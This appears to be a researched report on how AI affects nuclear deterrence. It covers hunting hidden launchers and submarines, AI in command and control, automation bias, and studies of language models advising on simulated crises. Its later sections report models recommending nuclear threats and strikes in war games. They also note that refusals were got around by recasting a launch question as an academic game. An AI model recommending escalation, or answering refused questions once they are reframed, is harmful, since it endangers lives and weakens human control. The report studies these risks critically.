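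How leaders respond to a report can matter as much as whether it is right. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek steadier relations with Moscow. If Miles is right, that scare was exaggerated, and Reagan became more conciliatory partly because of the exaggeration. A report that Soviet forces were on alert, with no mention that Soviet leaders were afraid, might have led him to put American forces on alert too. Warning software that detects only military preparations would also leave out whether the other side is afraid.

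AI is better suited to verifying arms control agreements than to warning of attack, because inspectors have time to check its results. If software wrongly counts an extra launcher, they can order another image or ask the other government for an explanation, and the false alarm delays them by a few weeks. Regular counts could also reassure each side that the other was not secretly building up its forces. But images good enough to count mobile launchers could help an attacker find them.

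## AI and nuclear deterrence: finding hidden weapons and running command systems

A counterforce attack is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons. A government sure that such an attack would destroy all of them would not have to fear retaliation. Schmidt's main nuclear worry in 2022 was that AI might make this possible. AI is also entering the systems that leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders, and it could do harm there even if every nuclear-armed submarine stays hidden.

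### How nuclear forces hide

Missile silos show up clearly in satellite images, so the missiles inside depend on concrete for protection, which is less effective than it used to be. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. The gain comes from better guidance, not from AI, but it makes deterrence rely more on hidden weapons.

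China and Russia put some of their missiles on large trucks. The crews can park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours, alongside Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. A searcher has to find all the launchers deep inside enemy territory within minutes or hours, while the crews try to stay hidden.

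Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in and need no escort. Chinese ones are easier to hear and leave from ports close to US allies. China therefore probably keeps them in nearby waters such as the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, where its own ships, aircraft and mines can threaten American submarines that come looking for them.

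### What AI adds to the search

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be very expensive. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) cites a 2007 Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 military radar satellites would cost at least $66 billion to build and run for 20 years. They could have produced detailed images of a given area at most 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as one of those military satellites, but hundreds or thousands of them could keep continuous watch.

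No team of analysts could look at all those images. Software can pick out the few vehicles that might be launchers, compare them with intercepted radio signals and past movements, and narrow the area that needs a closer look. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more data than its analysts can use. It also has plenty of pictures to train software on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

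Software could search for submarines by combining faint sounds from many sensors with magnetic readings and radar images of the waves a submarine makes. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the main technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and only gradually. Radar from space does poorly because submarines on patrol can easily move at 5 knots, and at that speed and a depth of 100 metres they make no detectable waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

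### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A launcher can move after a satellite spots it, so a warhead has to land near where the launcher will be by then. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive, by which time the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. That circle has 25 times the area one warhead covers, so the attacker would need about 25 warheads for each launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would take about 2,500 warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

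If the missile came from a submarine near the Chinese coast and took 10 minutes to arrive, the launcher could move less than 7 kilometres in that time, and about three warheads would be enough. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the number of warheads needed, and software that predicts the likely route would reduce it further. Correcting the missile's course in flight would help most, but the United States generally does not let its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals. Press quotes an expert who said American hackers would quickly break into enemy weapons that relied on such signals.

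Let *q* be the chance that the attack destroys any one launcher. With 100 launchers, the expected number of survivors is 100(1 − *q*). If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers needs a failure rate of no more than about one in a thousand. The probability of destroying each launcher, *q*, depends on several steps, any of which can fail. If the probability is 0.95 that software finds a launcher, 0.95 that it tracks the launcher until impact and 0.95 that the warhead works, then *q* is only about 0.86, and on average 14 of the 100 launchers survive.

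However, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because the attacker would probably use the same software against all of them. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the software works against Chinese camouflage and the attack destroys every launcher, and a 10 per cent chance that the camouflage defeats it and every launcher survives. The average is still ten survivors, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent instead of 0.003 per cent. Shared errors therefore make both complete success and complete failure far more likely than the simple formula suggests.

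The attacker also has to know *q*, which only an actual attack can really test. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that performed well until the testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles. It was then right 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent. A president who relied on a similar estimate for 100 launchers would expect ten to survive, when in fact 75 would.

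Missile defence would make the attacker's task easier. If *q* were 0.9, each launcher carried one warhead and interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that survived the attack, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 0.003 per cent to 13 per cent. Real missiles can carry several warheads and many decoys, which would lower the 13 per cent figure. But the example shows why Beijing might fear America's planned missile shield and its surveillance satellites more together than separately.

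No sane president would launch a surprise attack in peacetime if ten Chinese launchers would survive it. But in a crisis, a president who was convinced that China was about to fire would compare retaliation from those ten launchers with an attack from a hundred. Better tracking therefore lowers *a*, the loss from striking first in the first-strike model, even if the strike would fall far short of destroying every launcher.

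### Whether hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for about two decades that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. They warned early on that the United States "could conceivably disarm" Russia or China of long-range nuclear weapons, as quoted in a review from the scholarly forum ISSF. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they extended the argument to new sensors and computing, and recommended that Washington improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they concluded that survival through concealment "can no longer be assumed". Press says that drones and ground sensors now watch places that Cold War satellites saw only occasionally, and that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data.

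Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes the idea that more data will make hidden forces visible. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) summarises two arguments from Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and the data alone cannot show which parts to ignore. Second, as more sensors report, the computing needed to work out what is happening can grow faster than the supply of computers. Lin notes that the second argument applies to the worst cases, and that software may find a good enough answer in ordinary ones. An attacker would have to bet that the enemy had not created one of the worst cases.

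Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false radio signals and radar deception. A country can test such tricks on its own launchers, whose weaknesses it knows better than any attacker. Many ways of hiding launchers need no AI. Fetter and Sankaran recall a Soviet project for a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry, at a time when hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads. They also suggest that a military could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one.

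Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion about launchers and submarines. MacDonald (2023) found in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies had assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in how the launchers move could keep the missiles safe from combined satellite tracking. Lalwani gives netting over roads and decoy vehicles as examples of countermeasures. She also doubts that a president would believe it if told that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

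The evidence mostly favours submarines over those hunting them. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home, where they can protect submarines, than in a distant ocean. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) includes an objection that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical grounds for doubting American submarines. But an Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), warns in its subtitle that the task of keeping submarines undetected "may be insuperable". Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that China plans to use to find American and allied submarines in the western Pacific.

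Faster research could make these forecasts out of date. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork. A country well ahead in AI could then afford vast satellite networks, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors, and build them faster than its rival could respond. Because Pimpale's argument is about cost, some of Geist's objections don't apply to it. But a slow, deep submarine would still be invisible to radar. Pimpale suggests that lasers on satellites could find submarines down to 200 metres, but the lasers would need clear weather, and a rival would see the satellites being launched.

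Lieber and Press are probably right that nuclear weapons have become harder to hide than they were in 1985, but their critics have the better case when they argue that no government could count on destroying all of an enemy's weapons. China has more reason to worry than the United States or Russia because it has fewer warheads than either, and its submarines are easier to hear than American ones.

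### How fear alone could raise the danger

A government may act on the fear of losing its second-strike capability even if it never loses it. Press expects vulnerable countries to build more weapons, keep them on higher alert and trust each other less. Each of these responses makes sense to the country that adopts it. For example, if an attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying each launcher, a force of 20 has about a 12 per cent chance of losing them all, while a force of 100 has almost none. But a rival can see only the 80 new launchers, not the reason for building them.

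Dispersing nuclear forces also carries risks. Mobile launchers and submarines are most exposed in their garrisons and ports, so their survival depends on leaving in time. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites able to detect preparations for departure could give an attacker a reason to strike before the forces leave. The defender then has a reason to disperse them at the first sign of trouble, a move that American software in the Taiwan case flags as preparation for an attack.

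Launch on warning is the most dangerous of these responses. A country with this policy fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This protects even missiles in silos, because the silos are empty when the warheads hit, so an enemy gains much less from finding launchers. But leaders have to decide within minutes, from sensor data alone. A false alarm can then start a nuclear war, and because nuclear attacks are so rare, most alarms are false.

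### China's build-up and early-warning posture

For decades China kept a small arsenal that a larger power might have destroyed. Press notes that Chinese officials said assured retaliation was unnecessary, but they have clearly changed their minds. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected the number of warheads China could deliver to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The estimates of 600 to 620 warheads for 2026 are consistent with fast growth, although they count the whole stockpile, not only the warheads China could deliver. According to Perry World House, China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, two years after its second, and its motives remain uncertain.

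China has also built more than 300 silos in three desert fields since about 2020, and the US Defense Department believes that over 100 of them hold missiles. Silos cannot be hidden, so they make most sense for a country that wants to launch its missiles before the silos are hit, or to make an attacker use up warheads on them. Together with the new warning satellites, the silos are fairly good evidence that China is moving towards launch on warning, but not that it keeps all these missiles ready to fire in peacetime.

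AI probably explains little of this. Chinese experts worried about their mobile missiles long before modern AI. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, mainly because the American arsenal was so large. But Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously. Press attributes the change in posture to China's growing power and more active foreign policy. Zhang's explanation, that Chinese leaders now see the United States as their main adversary, doesn't depend on AI either.

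Still, AI may have added to China's fear for its nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 press report that the Pentagon was studying how to use AI to find nuclear missiles in North Korea and elsewhere. Chinese planners deciding on silos around 2020 had to consider what American satellites might be able to do by 2040. Worry about AI cannot be separated from worry about accurate conventional missiles and missile defence, since all three threaten the same forces.

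A war over Taiwan could endanger China's nuclear missile submarines even if nobody planned to disarm China. American submarines would hunt Chinese attack submarines, which threaten American ships, in some of the same waters where China keeps its missile submarines. Beijing might conclude that Washington was destroying China's nuclear forces one by one. Stefanick cites advice that the United States may have to limit its hunting there, even though this would put it at some military disadvantage. AI that distinguished submarine types by sound could help American crews avoid the missile submarines, but it could also help them find more submarines of both types. The problem is growing as China expands its undersea forces, a build-up that Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

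### Four uses of AI in nuclear command and control

An attacker who could not destroy the weapons might try to block the order to fire them. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a country uses to detect a nuclear attack and give nuclear orders. The United States has more than 150 separate systems for this, according to Lalwani. AI could sort warning data, plan options, keep the links running or authorise a launch, and these uses carry very different risks.

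AI could compare a satellite's warning with radar data and records of past launches. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that it might catch real attacks that older systems would miss. But there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. An enemy might also feed it false signals. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that humans should control early warning until engineers can prevent such spoofing and stop language models from making things up.

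Planning software could match weapons to targets and revise the plan when an airfield or a missile becomes unavailable. Much of this planning happens in peacetime, when officers have months to check the result. In a crisis, the software would have minutes to produce a short list of options for the president. Omitting the option to wait for a second report could do more damage than including a wrong target in a plan.

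Keeping communication links running is probably the safest use of AI in nuclear command. It might make a crisis calmer, because leaders who expect to be able to send orders after an attack have less reason to send them before one. Software could detect intruders in the network and route messages around damaged parts of it. Fetter and Sankaran describe how a network of 30,000 small satellites would keep about two dozen high above the horizon from any point on Earth, so an enemy could not cut communications by shooting down a few.

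AI could also help an attacker break into these networks. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, but he sees serious obstacles. An attacker would need to keep access for a long time without being noticed, and could not test the malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Cutting the communication links might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed.

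The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch, with its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". By most accounts, it looked for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it gave local commanders the authority to launch and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

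Perimeter was stabilising in one respect, because Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. *Out of the Loop Again* describes the same attraction for countries that fear a fast attack on their command systems. But the benefit depends on the system never mistaking a broken telephone line and an earthquake for a nuclear war, and an AI version could make new kinds of mistake. Submarines carrying sealed letters of instruction can provide much the same benefit without letting a machine decide whether a war has started.

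### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning at its highest confidence level. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction.

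Petrov doubted the warning because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellites were new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. Even so, he later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

The case shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong, and that a person may know something relevant that its designers left out. Oko's software did not account for how unlikely it was that a country would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. If the alarm had gone straight to a launch system, no one could have questioned it.

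*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have resulted in 1983 if Stanislav Petrov had trusted the Soviet warning system instead of reporting a false alarm. The danger was real, especially as relations with Washington were so bad that autumn, but no one can say how large it was. Petrov's report may not have been the only thing that prevented a war, because he could not launch missiles himself. His superiors and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide, and ground radars would still have detected no attack.

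One good decision also doesn't show that people reliably catch a machine's mistakes. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he believed that other officers on the rota would have passed the alarm on. Oko did not use machine learning, and better software might have recognised the sunlight and raised no alarm. The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could prevent false alarms like this one, but there is still a case for keeping an officer in Petrov's role, because the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

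### What Washington and Beijing say about their own systems

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI would help with the analysis behind nuclear decisions but must never make them.

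These statements allow a great deal of automation. An officer who examines the original infrared data and an officer who clicks "confirm" ten seconds after the software produces its assessment are both "in the loop." The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have no agreed definition of that phrase and no way to hold each other to one.

In May 2024 an American diplomat, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments to human control of nuclear weapons. China did so that November, in a statement agreed between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. Perry World House notes that governments have found it easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not yet made formal commitments.

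Chinese officials have been less specific about the steps that come before a decision to launch. Richter and Tom cite Chinese analysts who expect AI in early-warning sensors to give leaders more time. If China adopts launch on warning, its leaders will have to decide whether to fire using only the evidence from those sensors.

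## How people use AI advice, and how language models act in simulated crises

If software draws up the three options a president sees on a screen, it has already excluded all others, even though the president still controls the decision, as Washington and Beijing have promised. Officers far below the president may choose from such lists many times a day. How much this matters depends on how readily people accept a machine's advice and on what the machine advises. Psychologists can test how readily volunteers accept advice, and researchers have begun to study what language models recommend in simulated crises.

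### Options, confidence and time

In the Taiwan case, a decision-support system ranks a strike on the Chinese launchers first. An officer in a hurry will probably compare it with the options below it, and may not think of one that is missing, such as waiting for another satellite pass. The options listed also strongly affect what language models recommend. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as advisers to governments in invented disputes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was also an option. People also tend to choose the middle option, so a planner who adds an attack on Chinese airfields can make a strike on the launchers look moderate.

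A confidence figure next to an option is the software's own estimate, although it looks like a measurement. The US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program, for example, was far less accurate than it estimated. Language models often give no figure, and a staff officer who shortens their answer for a superior may leave out a caveat that appears late in the text.

Checking also takes time. At the pace army leaders hoped for in the Maven exercises, an officer would have 72 seconds per target, enough to look at an image again but not to call the unit that took it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that speed pushes people towards quick judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, instead of slow deliberation.

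Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the software is wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the officer catches. The share of cases in which a mistake gets through is

*e*(1 − *d*)

If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the officer catches 60 per cent of the errors, mistakes get through in 4 per cent of cases. Suppose a new version is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, but the officer trusts it more and catches only 10 per cent of its errors. Mistakes then get through in 4.5 per cent of cases, even though the software makes half as many errors.

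### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the Patriot's software mistook a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated decision aid made an error and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

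Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles in the sky, so even a fairly accurate system would have produced many false alarms. Crews could not simply ignore the alarms, because Iraq was firing real missiles and hesitation could also kill people. Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, knew that his system was new and unreliable, whereas the Patriot crews had a mature weapon and routinely accepted its answer by default.

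### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people defer to AI by surveying about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was right.

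Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so it would contradict a participant about half the time, however skilled the participant was. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they gave way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. This was partly understandable, since their own answers were barely better than chance in the practice rounds, where they got an average of 2.65 out of five right.

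How often people deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance that a person would change their answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits. Harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, raised the chance of switching by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points.

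Participants switched their answers most often on the advice of the well-tested human analyst, and favoured the AI over the human only when both were still in training. Those with a perfect practice score followed the well-tested human in about 24 per cent of rounds, the well-tested AI in about 20 per cent and the untested AI in 16 per cent. Replacing a trusted intelligence officer with software might therefore make a commander slightly more sceptical of the advice.

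Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone does not show automation bias. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI used an algorithm's advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Training therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad as well as making them warier.

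The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn say that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they see no reason why soldiers would do it differently. That is plausible for someone watching a radar screen but less so for a president considering war, and they cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. But the experiment may understate how often people defer to AI, because participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice. An officer who opens a screen with the launchers already labelled has no earlier judgement to compare with the label.

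### The first crisis games

Whether deferring to AI is dangerous depends on the advice it gives. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of how language models handle a crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they used five commercially or freely available models to play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated during a simulation, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the same study more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that most models escalated and that arms races ended in nuclear use only in rare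 cases.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but most newer work lacks a comparison with experts.

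### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

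Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised them one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

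At least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The 95 per cent figure may be a little high because Payne ranked a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a side that only made the threat also counts as having crossed the threshold. He reports three such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

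Full nuclear war was rare, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents pushed lesser nuclear moves to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Of the 268 nuclear moves that Payne could follow up, only 25 per cent led the opponent to de-escalate.

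GPT-5.2 escalated more when games had a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost to both other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. In one of these fixed-length games, Gemini predicted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear level, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into an all-out attack. A tool advising a president could make the same error if it concluded from Beijing's past restraint that Beijing was bluffing.

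But Payne's games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, he told the model that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told it that defeat would mean the leadership's imprisonment or execution. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he thinks time pressure is the likelier explanation, given how consistently each model behaved across scenarios.

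### Two benchmarks from CSIS

In a 2025 benchmark, the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked models separate multiple-choice questions instead of having them play long games. The benchmark used 400 scenarios and 66,473 questions, most of which differed only in the countries named. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. With three options, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose force 26 percentage points more often than the large version.

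For the 2026 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and tested eight newer models on them, four of them Chinese. Varying the countries and wording turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

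The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Choosing at random among the five options would have given 40 per cent. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues worry more about the threats, because tools that suggest them so readily could help make them seem normal.

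A model's nationality did not predict its behaviour. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, recommended nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended them least often. The country receiving the advice mattered more. On average, models recommended nuclear options to North Korea 31 per cent of the time and to the United States 10 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states. This reverses part of the 2025 pattern, in which models recommended more force to the United States than to China. The two benchmarks used different models and asked about different weapons, so neither shows a lasting bias for or against a country. Some of the differences may reflect real policy. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

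The most worrying result for military users is how often a model gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. DeepSeek did so for 42 per cent. If a tool recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff that asks the same question five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the tool recommended one, and show the commander only that answer.

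Gemini recommended no escalation in a crisis more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent. The arms control questions allowed only yes or no as an answer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, the models proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14 rejections on arms control.

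### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a struggle over resources, after nine rounds of scripted escalation. The model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. Alpha was losing in one version, level in another and winning comfortably in the third. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

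Five of the models launched in most runs of every version and language. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often, and their launch rates varied with the language. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning, the rates were 40 per cent in English and 0 per cent in Japanese.

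The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. With Alpha winning and the question in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The moral consequences of a strike often came up in its Japanese reasoning, though they were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped the training data, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

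Without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs. Adding one sentence that told it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. This less striking comparison may matter more to a planning staff, because an officer could add such a sentence to a prompt without expecting it to change the advice. Touchent did not test Chinese, which a Chinese planner would presumably use.

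### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues in 2026 all tested GPT-5.2, so their results for it can be compared.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Pick one of five options, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a rival for up to 40 turns | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
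| Payne, with a deadline | Win by turn 12, 15 or 20 | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent | Make one move, where launching wins safely | 93–100% of runs |

Some of these rates count single answers and others count whole games, and a long game offers many chances to escalate. Even so, a range from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent is too wide to reflect a fixed tendency in the model. The rules of each test probably explain most of the range. In Payne's games, the side with the more escalatory move gained territory each turn, and enough territory won the game. In the first-strike model's terms, Touchent set *a*, the cost of striking first, to zero. A human playing a board game under those rules might also launch, and that would not show that the player was dangerous.

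Touchent chose the game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the same question was presented as a move in an academic game. This supports the objection that models treat such tests as fiction, and it means that the launch rates are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real request. But it also shows that a change of wording can get around a refusal, and military planners routinely describe real plans as exercises and scenarios.

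Payne answers a related criticism, that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He argues that some familiar setting is useful, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently with identical briefings. He adds that imitating the Cold War should have produced careful crisis management, not nuclear strikes within a few turns. He answers that criticism well but doesn't address the scoring. All three models played under rules that rewarded escalation, so the differences between them are better evidence than the high overall rate.

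Jensen and colleagues defend their multiple-choice format by arguing that military staffs also give commanders a short list of courses of action. To test whether their list was too narrow, they offered "None of the above" on a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions. But the list didn't include sending the rival a private message or asking for more information, which might be the best choices in the Taiwan case.

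Human players also escalate. People made the decisions in the US Air Force war game of 2004, which escalated out of control, and three of Lin-Greenberg's seven teams recommended a military strike. Unless people play the same game for comparison, a model's high rate of escalation may reflect the game more than the model. Payne and Touchent had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare with their models' answers.

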